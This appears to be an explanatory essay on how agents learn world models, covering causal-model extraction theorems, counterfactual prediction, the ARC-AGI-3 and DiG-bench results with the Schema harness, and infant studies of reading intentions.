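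"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves a theorem about an agent that has to make good decisions after many different changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. If its regret stays low under all the changes, its decisions alone are enough to recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward.

The kitchen example shows how a robot's decisions can reveal its causal model. The robot sees the light and decides whether to fetch milk. Fetching milk earns +1 if steam follows and −1 if it doesn't. With probability q, a tester forces the light on, and otherwise leaves it alone. The robot knows q but not whether the tester intervened on this visit.

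If the resident's wish causes both the light and the steam, the light becomes less informative as q rises. The probability that the light is on and steam follows is 0.27 + 0.03q, and the probability that the light is on and no steam follows is 0.07 + 0.63q. The two are equal at q = 1/3. When the light is on, an optimal robot fetches milk if q is below 1/3 and stays put if q is above 1/3.

If the light starts the kettle through a shared circuit, steam follows 79% of the time no matter who switched the light on, so an optimal robot fetches milk at every value of q. A tester who doesn't know the wiring can therefore tell the two kitchens apart by checking whether the robot stops fetching milk at some value of q.

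In their proof, Richens and Everitt try mixtures of many interventions, find the points at which the best decision changes, and use them to work out the probabilities and arrows of the causal model. For optimal agents the result is exact, even for hidden variables that the agent never sees. For other agents, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05 per visit, it may switch decisions anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.42, so the tester learns less about the kitchen. Weak causal links can then be missing from the recovered model.

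They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what the treatment has changed, so she has to know how it affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms.

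The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent that copes with only some of them may have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its reward. Fetching milk satisfies this assumption because it has no effect on whether the resident makes tea. Pressing the light switch in the kitchen with the shared circuit doesn't satisfy it, and neither do most reinforcement learning problems. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proof and expect the result to hold without it, but they haven't proved this.

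### Reaching many goals requires a model of what actions do

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover agents that change their environment. It applies to agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment whose rules stay fixed. A goal may have several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and its depth is the number of steps. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

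In the proof, the agent reveals a probability through a bet. Suppose a lamp has a loose contact and comes on for half of all presses of its switch. A tester lets a robot choose between two goals: step left and then have the lamp come on at most r times in ten presses, or step right and then have it come on more than r times in ten presses. The robot's first step commits it to one of the goals.

With r = 4, going left succeeds 38% of the time and going right 62%, so the best robot goes right. With r = 5, the percentages are reversed, so it goes left. A tester who sees the robot change direction between r = 4 and r = 5 can conclude that the lamp works on roughly 45% to 55% of presses, without pressing the switch or looking inside the robot. Goals with more presses narrow this range.

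In general, for a transition whose true probability is P, an agent with failure rate δ at depth n determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lamp, P is 0.5 and the top of the fraction is 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the bottom is 9 at depth 11 and 90 at depth 101.

| Failure rate | Largest error at depth 11 | Largest error at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
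| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

An agent that does badly at very long goals can therefore reveal about as much as one that does well at short goals. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and an actual agent may reveal more.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a kettle boils over on one use in a hundred, the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be up to 0.015, which is larger than the probability of 0.01. An agent this capable could behave as if the kettle never boiled over. This is a concern when using the extracted model to check an agent for safety, because accidents tend to be rare.

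An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. To turn on the lamp right away, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not whether that action works 90% or 20% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent, even if it always picks the best action.

They also tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on varying amounts of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This environment is much simpler than a real one such as a kitchen, and they leave scaling the method to later work.

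### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, so it doesn't cover a robot that can't see whether the resident wants tea. It also assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails once the robot has broken the teapot.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes some of these restrictions by allowing agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. But if all states look alike to the agent, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from it.

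For agents that choose at random, he requires a failure rate below one half. In the lamp example, a robot that tosses a coin between left and right succeeds half of the time whatever r is, and the best robot succeeds at most 100% of the time. The coin-tosser therefore has a failure rate of at most one half, even though it knows nothing about the lamp. An agent with a failure rate below one half has to favour the better option when the odds are lopsided enough, so a tester can find out where its preference changes.

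Cifuentes's error bound is slightly worse than the original. For the lamp, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 presses, it is about 0.08. He counts each press as two steps, one to reach and press the switch and one for the result, and adds one step for the first move, so 100 presses make a goal of depth 201. Few people would give a robot a goal that deep, so the bounds are more useful as evidence that a general agent can't avoid learning its environment than as a practical test.

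Neither version guarantees a full causal model. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables, X and Y, that change together. An agent can know the probability of every next combination of X and Y after each of its actions, and reach every goal as well as possible, without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If light and steam always appear together after a robot's command "start the kettle", the robot doesn't need to know which causes the other until the environment changes, for example when somebody replaces the bulb. An agent therefore needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals.

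### A model in the policy may not be in use

One objection to both theorems is that extracting a model from an agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the agent uses one. For example, a robot could look up the best first step for every bet about the lamp in a huge printed table. A tester would recover the lamp's probability from the robot's answers, although nothing in the robot ever estimates a probability or looks ahead. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

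The difference matters when the goals change, as it did for DQN in Frostbite, because the table has no entry for a new goal. But extraction may be enough for a company that wants to inspect an agent it didn't build, because the recovered model describes the real environment and the company can plan with it or check it.

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers can change the model inside the agent and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board inside it, and altered that representation. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training data.

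This is better evidence of use than a good score, but the tester has to decide beforehand what to look for, such as the state of the board. A second network trained to read the first one may also compute some of the answer itself. Richens and colleagues add that the Othello kind of test recovers the state of the world, but not necessarily the rules by which it changes.

### What would have happened instead

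A model that perfectly predicts the effects of actions can still fail to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same circumstances. Suppose a boat steers for a mooring and misses it because of an unseen current. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine whether another heading would have reached the mooring in that same current without further assumptions, no matter how much data it has.

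The proof uses a small example. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Action a always gives the outcome U. The alternative action gives U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. In both worlds, repeated trials of either action give numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if action a produced 0.8, the alternative would have produced 0.8 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. No experiment that takes one action per event can tell the worlds apart, because that would require taking both actions with the same U.

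A generative model that turns random noise into an outcome doesn't determine what would have happened under another action. One could infer the noise that produced the observed outcome and reuse it for the other action, but training doesn't determine how the noise for one action corresponds to the noise for the other. Reversing the noise for only one of the actions leaves every prediction the same but changes the counterfactual.

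For many physical systems there is a usable assumption. If the boat's engine and the current push on it separately, the current moves the boat about as far on one heading as on another. The researchers therefore take the observed outcome and add the difference that the ordinary model predicts between the two actions:

outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a.

Suppose the model predicts that heading east takes the boat 10 m east and heading north takes it 10 m north. The boat heads east and ends up 10 m east and 3 m north, so the current must have pushed it 3 m north. If it had headed north instead, it would have ended up about 13 m north. The ordinary model alone would predict 10 m, because it averages over all the currents the boat might have met.

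The correction is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add up, and the researchers prove that no other rule is exact in every such world. When the effects don't quite add up, the correction works better over short periods. On a different heading, the boat reaches slightly different water, where the current may be different, but it can't get far in a short time. The share of the uncertainty that remains is roughly proportional to the square of the time between observations, so halving that time cuts the share to about a quarter.

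The researchers tested the rule on simulated systems, including a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm, a container of liquid and an underwater vehicle. Their model took images as input and learned from about 8,000 recorded episodes per system. On the first four systems, it explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. A predictor with a perfect simulator but no information about which disturbance had occurred explained only about 50%.

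Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Copying the observed outcome, as if the action made no difference, explained between 7% and 44% of the variance. Using the observed outcome of a different event explained almost none, and sometimes did worse than a constant guess. The underwater vehicle needed more data, reaching 71–74% with the same number of episodes and 90–94% with sixteen times as many.

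The corrected predictions also helped a planner choose actions. After each event, the planner had to find the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the correction and 9–25% without it. A planner with the perfect simulator but no knowledge of the disturbance succeeded in 14–23%. With two more tries on the same event, the planner using the corrected model succeeded in 51–97%.

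The correction helps on the next action only if the disturbance lasts. When a fault persisted for a whole episode, the correction raised the success rate over three actions from 4–25% to 11–51%. It made little difference when the disturbance changed with each action. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 percentage points because the planner was correcting for its own prediction errors.

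### Where the correction breaks

The rule fails when the disturbance changes how strongly the action works. Suppose a worn motor delivers between 60% and 100% of what the robot commands, 80% on average. The robot commands 10 cm forward and moves 6 cm. If it had commanded 10 cm backward instead, it would have moved 6 cm backward. The ordinary model predicts 8 cm backward. The corrected model predicts 10 cm backward, since −8 + (6 − 8) = −10, so the correction doubles the error from 2 cm to 4 cm.

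To measure this, the researchers divide the squared error of the corrected prediction by the squared error of the best prediction that ignores the outcome. A ratio below 1 means the correction helps. In the example with U and 1 − U, the ratio is 4 when the true world is 1 − U.

| Situation in the simulations | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Constant offset in a motor, measured on the part it moves | at most 0.03 |
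| Boat in a current with eddies 5 boat lengths wide | 0.08 |
| Boat in a current with eddies 1.25 boat lengths wide | 0.49 |
| Underwater vehicle, scored on the cosine of its pitch angle | 1.67 |
| Motor that delivers a varying fraction of the command | about 2 |
| Boat in an even current, predicted in raw pixels | 2.13 |

The last row is surprising, because an even current is the ideal case for the rule. The current's effect is additive in the boat's position but not in the pixels of an image. Adding the difference between two average images to a photograph of the boat leaves a dark patch where the boat was and a blurred copy where it should be. The same correction is almost exact when the model first estimates the boat's position from the image. The choice of coordinates also matters for the underwater vehicle, where using the sine of the pitch angle instead of the cosine lowers the ratio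 from 1.67 to 0.

The rule also fails when objects come into contact. A small change in the command can determine whether a simulated pusher touches a block, and so whether the block moves at all. Even with exact predictions from the simulator, the corrected estimates of the block's velocity were worse than estimates that ignored the outcome. This is a serious limitation for a kitchen robot, which spends much of its time picking things up and putting them down.

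All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers set the disturbance to account for about half of the variation. The possible gain is smaller when the disturbance accounts for less.

In real use, an agent also can't compute the error ratio from its own records, for the same reason it can't tell U from 1 − U. It can detect some bad cases from its records. For example, if the results spread out more when the commands are larger, a worn motor is a likely cause. But the agent can't use its records to confirm that the ratio is small.

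Records of a person's actions can also mislead, for the same reason as the records of the resident's light switch. If a skipper feels a current that the model doesn't observe and steers against it, the logged heading depends on that current. An autopilot's log doesn't have this problem if the autopilot steers using only data the model also has, with some random variation.

The agent can check the rule when a disturbance lasts long enough for it to try two actions. A robot with a worn motor can command a small movement, then a large one, and see whether the shortfall stays the same or grows with the command. If the shortfall grows, adding a fixed correction is the wrong rule for that motor.

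## Learning an unfamiliar environment in few actions

A robot can detect a worn motor with two test movements only because it already knows what motors do and how they wear out. An agent that doesn't know what its controls do, or what it is supposed to achieve, has to learn much more from each action. People can learn new video games this way in minutes. AI systems couldn't until 2026, and how they caught up depended heavily on what they had learned beforehand.

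### Slow learning that makes later learning fast

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick et al., 2019) gives two reasons why deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it has to do this in small steps because large ones would overwrite what it learned before. It also starts with weak assumptions, so it could learn almost anything and needs a lot of data to rule out the alternatives.

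An agent can avoid learning in small steps by storing its experiences and looking them up. To judge an action, it compares the present situation with the stored ones and averages what followed, giving similar cases more weight. Suppose the kitchen robot has fetched milk three times, for rewards of +1, +1 and −1, on mornings whose similarity to this one is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Its estimate is (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.1)/1.6, or about 0.88. One more visit can change this estimate a lot without changing any network weights. But the robot needs a good measure of similarity, which a network learns slowly.

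To remedy weak assumptions, researchers can train a network with short-term memory on many related tasks. Its weights slowly come to encode what the tasks have in common. Even if the weights are then frozen, the network still learns a new task of the same kind, because its memory of recent results affects its next choice.

Botvinick and colleagues compare this to a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which had food under it. After six tries with the same pair, they got a new pair. Over many pairs, they learned to choose correctly from the second try on, since the first try showed which object had the food, whichever one they had picked. They became this fast by practicing on many earlier pairs, and what they learned would have been useless in a game where the food moved to the other object after every try.

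A large language model fits the same description. Training it takes an enormous amount of text, but the trained model can learn a rule from a few lines of input without any change to its weights.

### People against deep networks, and an agent with theories

People learned quickly in several early comparisons with learning agents, including the one on Frostbite between DQN and a professional tester. Dubey and colleagues (2018) studied why in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer use some of their ordinary knowledge, for example by changing how objects looked. The time people needed to finish the game rose from about two minutes to over twenty in the worst case. So people, too, relied on slow learning, which they had done before the game.

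*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which starts out assuming that a game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when they touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It writes its guesses about these as a program for a game simulator, updates their probabilities as it plays, and brings objects together to find out what happens. It plans by running the simulator.

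EMPA learned 90 Atari-style games about as efficiently as people did, in minutes of play, while deep networks needed far more play. However, the researchers had supplied the language EMPA used to represent rules, and the games were written in a language of that kind. EMPA could not have learned a rule that its language couldn't express. EMPA is now mainly of historical interest, because language models can write rules in ordinary programming languages, which removes much of this restriction.

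### ARC-AGI-3: no instructions, no stated goal

ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark mentioned earlier, came out in March 2026. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Players get no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so players can rely only on general ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and agents with goals.

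*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called LS20, in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target in shape and colour. Touching a moving marker rotates the symbol. Moving uses up energy, which yellow stations restore, but each station works only once. Players have to discover these rules by moving around, and later levels combine them. To make winning by luck unlikely, the foundation rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

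The foundation made 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are used to test commercial models and 55 are kept for its competition. It tested each game on ten members of the public and accepted it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, though many individual players didn't finish.

### The score, with a worked level

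For level number l, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the level's score as

S(l) = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

and S(l) is 0 if the agent doesn't finish the level. If a game has n levels and the agent finishes the first k, its score is

min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S(1) + 2·S(2) + … + k·S(k)) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

Later levels therefore count more, and an agent can't make up for an unfinished level by playing the others very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

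Level 6 of the seven-level game VC33 takes people about 50 actions. An agent that takes 80 gets (50/80)² ≈ 0.39 for that level. The weights of the seven levels add up to 28, so the level contributes 6 × 0.39/28, or about 8 points, instead of the 21 points for matching people. An agent that takes 40 would get 1.56 without the cap, and gets 1.15 with it. (The foundation's paper writes the formula slightly differently, with the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32.)

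The baseline h is the median action count among first-time players who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count and capped the score for each level at 1. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, that method made luck too important, because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score.

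People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a score of 100% is better than typical human play. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the games reserved for testing commercial models. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on those games with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the program around a model that determines what it sees, what it can keep in memory and which tools it can use.

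| Model | Released in 2026 | Training data up to | Score, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | January 2025 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | December 2025 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | January 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | February 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | May 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | April 2026 | 62.7% |

Three of the public games had been out since a preview in July 2025, but only the last two models could have been trained on the whole public set. The foundation deliberately made the games in this test unlike the public ones, but exposure to the format may still have helped. The newer models are also stronger overall, and we can't separate the two explanations from the scores alone.

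The Standard harness gives every model the same bare interface, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argue that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 pictures fit, fewer than the 50 actions that a single level of VC33 can take. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a larger gap in its own tests.

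ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% at best with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The jump from 7.8% to 99.9% that many reports quoted compares Sol with the Standard harness to Astra with the adapter.

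In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider adapter. Systems other than large commercial models also improved. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries must run offline. Banwait's agent had scored 16.53 under the competition's limits weeks earlier.

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many as the baseline on average. ARC Prize had expected models to solve some games but waste many more actions than people do. It now thinks this happens mainly with brute-force methods, and that once a strong model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

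### Schema: a theory written as a program

ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes read like code, with compact symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In another harness, where it could run programs, Astra wrote its own simulators and route planners for each game. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes this way of working compulsory. The language model's weights never change. Everything it learns about a game goes into a program, which it improves in four steps:

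1. Write the theory. The program P takes the current picture o, an action a and an internal state z, which holds information that the picture doesn't show. It returns the predicted next picture and the next internal state: (next o, next z) = P(z, o, a).
2. Replay the history. The harness runs P on every action taken so far and lists each prediction that disagrees with what happened. A program passes only if the list is empty.
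3. Search inside the program. The agent names a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a place where it can test a doubtful rule. A search procedure then tries sequences of actions in P, which uses up no real actions.
4. Act and compare. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction it cancels the rest and returns the surprise to the model.

In LS20, for example, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange when the player moved, but it turned blue. In the replay, the program predicted 138 of 139 actions correctly. After the model added a rule for colour changes, the program predicted all 139 correctly, and a search through 795 simulated states found a 15-action plan to finish the level.

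EMPA's approach was similar, but researchers fixed its rule language and learning procedure in advance. In Schema, the language model determines what counts as an object, when to experiment and when to revise. The Dreamer agents also plan inside a learned model, but theirs is a network that takes many real steps to fit, while a language model that can write code can add a rule after one unexpected observation. Large weight changes can also disrupt what a network has already learned. Schema's repeated replay protects against a similar problem by immediately exposing any revision that breaks an old prediction.

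Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which have 183 levels in total. They compared it with each model developer's own coding harness, which also lets the model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Developer's coding harness | Schema | Games finished in Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
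| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

In ARC Prize's basic harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Fable 5 in Schema finished all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, 57% of the human total of 17,135. The human total is the sum of the baselines for each level, so no single person played all of it. Fable used fewer actions than the baseline on 163 levels, and the extra credit for those levels mostly makes up for the other 20, bringing the score close to 100%.

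### Which part does the work

Zeng and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out what each contributes, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

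The gaps in the table are uncertain, because chance differences between runs may be about as large as some of them. On the same ten games, the complete system averaged 84.8% in the main test, about 12 points more than in this comparison. This comparison's limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the difference, because in the main test Opus never finished a level after its 956th action in a game.

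The records of individual games are more convincing, because they show how things went wrong. In the game AR25, without the replay, the model revised its program to explain a new level. The revised program got only 1 of 16 actions right on the first level, where the old one had got all 16 right. In LS20, without the search, the model's program passed all 252 checks, but the model worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions on a level that the complete system finished in 65.

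The worst waste came from continuing a plan after one of its predictions had failed. In LS20, the model assumed that energy stations were reusable and committed to a plan of 43 actions. The first action showed that a station disappears after use, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions in this version came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

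### DiG-bench: finding a rule before the lives run out

*DiG-bench* (Battleday and colleagues, 2026) tests similar skills with text. It has 70 games, 21 of them public. The player sees short strings of characters and has to work out the rules and how to win with few lives. Each game was solved by at least one first-time human player. The best model in the benchmark's own tests, Claude Opus 5, won 71.4% of the games overall and 40% in the two hardest of the seven tiers.

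In one game, the player can ask whether strings of the letters a to d satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify eight new strings and loses a life for each mistake. With GPT-6 Astra in Schema, the agent learned that "a" is accepted and guessed that accepted strings end in a. When "ba" failed, it guessed that they also have to start with a. It then tried "ac", which should have failed under that guess, but it was accepted. Most of Wason's subjects rarely made a test like this. The agent next guessed that a string needs more a's than b's, and the answers to three more questions fit this rule. After 12 questions in total, it classified all eight strings correctly.

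Zeng and colleagues ran Astra three times at each level of reasoning effort on the 21 public games.

| Reasoning effort | Games won, basic harness (average) | Games won, Schema (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

The claim that Schema solves all 21 games is based on one of the three runs at maximum effort. The remaining failures are nearly all in the hardest tier, where Schema won 17 of 27 attempts and the basic harness won 5. Schema's advantage over the basic harness in the other tiers comes mostly from runs with less reasoning. In one set of runs at medium effort, Schema lost 34 lives and the basic harness lost 96.

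A program also preserves what an agent has learned for longer than notes do. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect, the agent learned in one room that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it found an icy maze in another room. Its working memory had been summarised many times since, but the rule was still in the program. The agent only had to add the new room's layout, and a search then found a 38-action route to the gem. All the program's predictions along the route were correct. The agent collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29, and the best of them collected 80.

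### Credit to the harness or to the model

Schema's ARC-AGI-3 results come from the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not put public scores on its official leaderboard. The public games are easier, and anyone who builds a harness can study them first. The foundation once hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

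Two facts count in Schema's favour. The training data of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol end before most of the public games came out, so these models could have memorised at most the few games from the preview. Schema also did well on DiG-bench and MazeBench, which have little in common with ARC-AGI-3. Still, nobody has published a score for it on the private games.

The format in which a model receives the game may explain part of any harness's success. Banwait ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of LS20, changing only the input. When the model received the grid as raw numbers, it used up its allowance of 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture of the grid it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code it needed 6. Banwait concludes that models fail at seeing the board rather than at planning, though he ran each condition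 only once. The foundation draws the opposite conclusion from its 97.1% result, because that model received the grid in the usual format. The two findings may be compatible, because the harness in the foundation's example let the model run code on its past observations, and code can find the objects in a grid of numbers.

The DiG-bench table suggests that a harness helps most when the model reasons least. Schema more than doubles the number of wins at medium effort but adds only about two at maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra only had to keep its own reasoning to reach 99.9% on the harder private games, with no compulsory program, search tool or replay. The foundation expected this kind of shift from harness to model. It cites chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an external technique and later became part of models such as OpenAI's o1.

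### What the action count leaves out

An action count leaves out a model's training, which is the slow learning that Botvinick and colleagues describe. Two months before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet, one of its designers, argued with colleagues in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) that AI reasoning works only where a model's training has covered the subject and something can check its answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Astra's results weaken the argument, because the private games were meant to be new to every model. But a model that has read a vast amount of code and writing about games may have little to learn beyond the details of a new one. Dubey's players similarly relied on their experience with ordinary objects.

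The action count leaves out computation, which can be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The extra computation isn't necessarily wasteful, since Schema spent about 15% less per finished level on DiG-bench than the basic harness did. But an agent that can compute between moves without penalty has an advantage it would lose in a kitchen, where milk can boil over while it searches.

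The games are also much more regular than a kitchen. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 changes until the player acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Schema depends on this regularity because it counts a single wrong prediction as evidence against the program. In the kitchen, steam followed on 30% of the visits when the robot turned on the light, because someone wanted tea and the robot couldn't see that. A program without chance in its rules can do no better than predict no steam every time, which is wrong on three visits in ten. The agent would keep stopping to look for a rule that explains the exceptions, and with enough effort it could write one that fits every past visit but doesn't help predict future ones. Some researchers have written programs that predict probabilities instead, but then one surprise no longer refutes a theory, and the robot again needs many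 visits.

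## How people read each other's intentions

The robot treats the steam it finds on three visits in ten as noise, because it can't tell that the resident wants tea. A guest who sees her pick up the tea tin infers that she wants tea and expects steam. Psychologists have studied how people make such inferences, at what age they start, and how much practice they need. Much of the evidence comes from babies, who have had the least time to learn.

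### What babies expect of a reaching hand

Babies can't describe what they think, so researchers often measure how long babies look at things. A baby watches an event repeatedly until she loses interest, then sees two altered versions of it. If she looks longer at one of them, she presumably finds it newer or less expected.

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed babies a hand reaching for one of two toys until they lost interest, then swapped the toys. The hand then either reached to the same place and took the other toy, or reached to the other place and took the same toy. A baby who had noticed only the movement should be surprised by the new path and look longer at it, while one who had noticed the goal should look longer at the new toy. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer at the new toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. The effect disappeared when a rod the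 size of an arm touched the toy, or when a mechanical claw took it.

In a later review, Woodward argues against the idea that the hand simply drew babies' attention to whatever it touched. One reason is that babies respond differently when a person touches the toy but the action is ambiguous.

A baby can know what someone wants without knowing how they will get it. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether babies expect an agent to take a sensible route to its goal. Twelve-month-olds watched a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The babies looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen that movement before. Another group had first seen the same jumps with the barrier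 off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These babies did not look longer at the jump.

Infants have attributed goals to circles, which have no faces or hands, and Surian and Geraci (2012) cite experiments in which infants did the same for a box and a shapeless furry object. The way Woodward's rod and claw moved probably explains why infants didn't attribute goals to them. A box that starts moving by itself and changes course when its target moves looks like an agent, but a claw that always follows the same path could be a machine.

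### Failed attempts, odd methods and offers of help

In all these experiments the agent reached its goal, so babies could have learned which result usually follows which movement. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) included failed attempts, in which the result never appeared. The study tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects made for the experiment, such as a dumbbell that came apart if somebody pulled hard. One group saw an adult do the intended act with each object three times, in about 20 seconds. Another group saw the adult try and fail three times, without looking or sounding disappointed. With the dumbbell, for example, his hand slipped off the end. In one control group he handled the objects in some other way, and in the other he didn't touch them. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

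| What the child saw | Intended acts performed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The complete act | 3.8 |
| Only failed attempts | 4.0 |
| The adult handling the object in another way | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

Children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the act succeed, and they didn't take much longer (5.1 seconds on average, against 4.0). Eight out of ten completed the act with the first object, so they weren't learning what to do from one object to the next.

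In a second experiment with 60 children, a machine with pincers made the same pulling and slipping movements on the dumbbell. Only 10% of the children who watched the machine then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals. The comparison used only one of the five objects, though, and a machine that moved less rigidly might have led more children to pull the dumbbell apart. He leaves open whether children of this age think of intentions as states of mind that cause behaviour.

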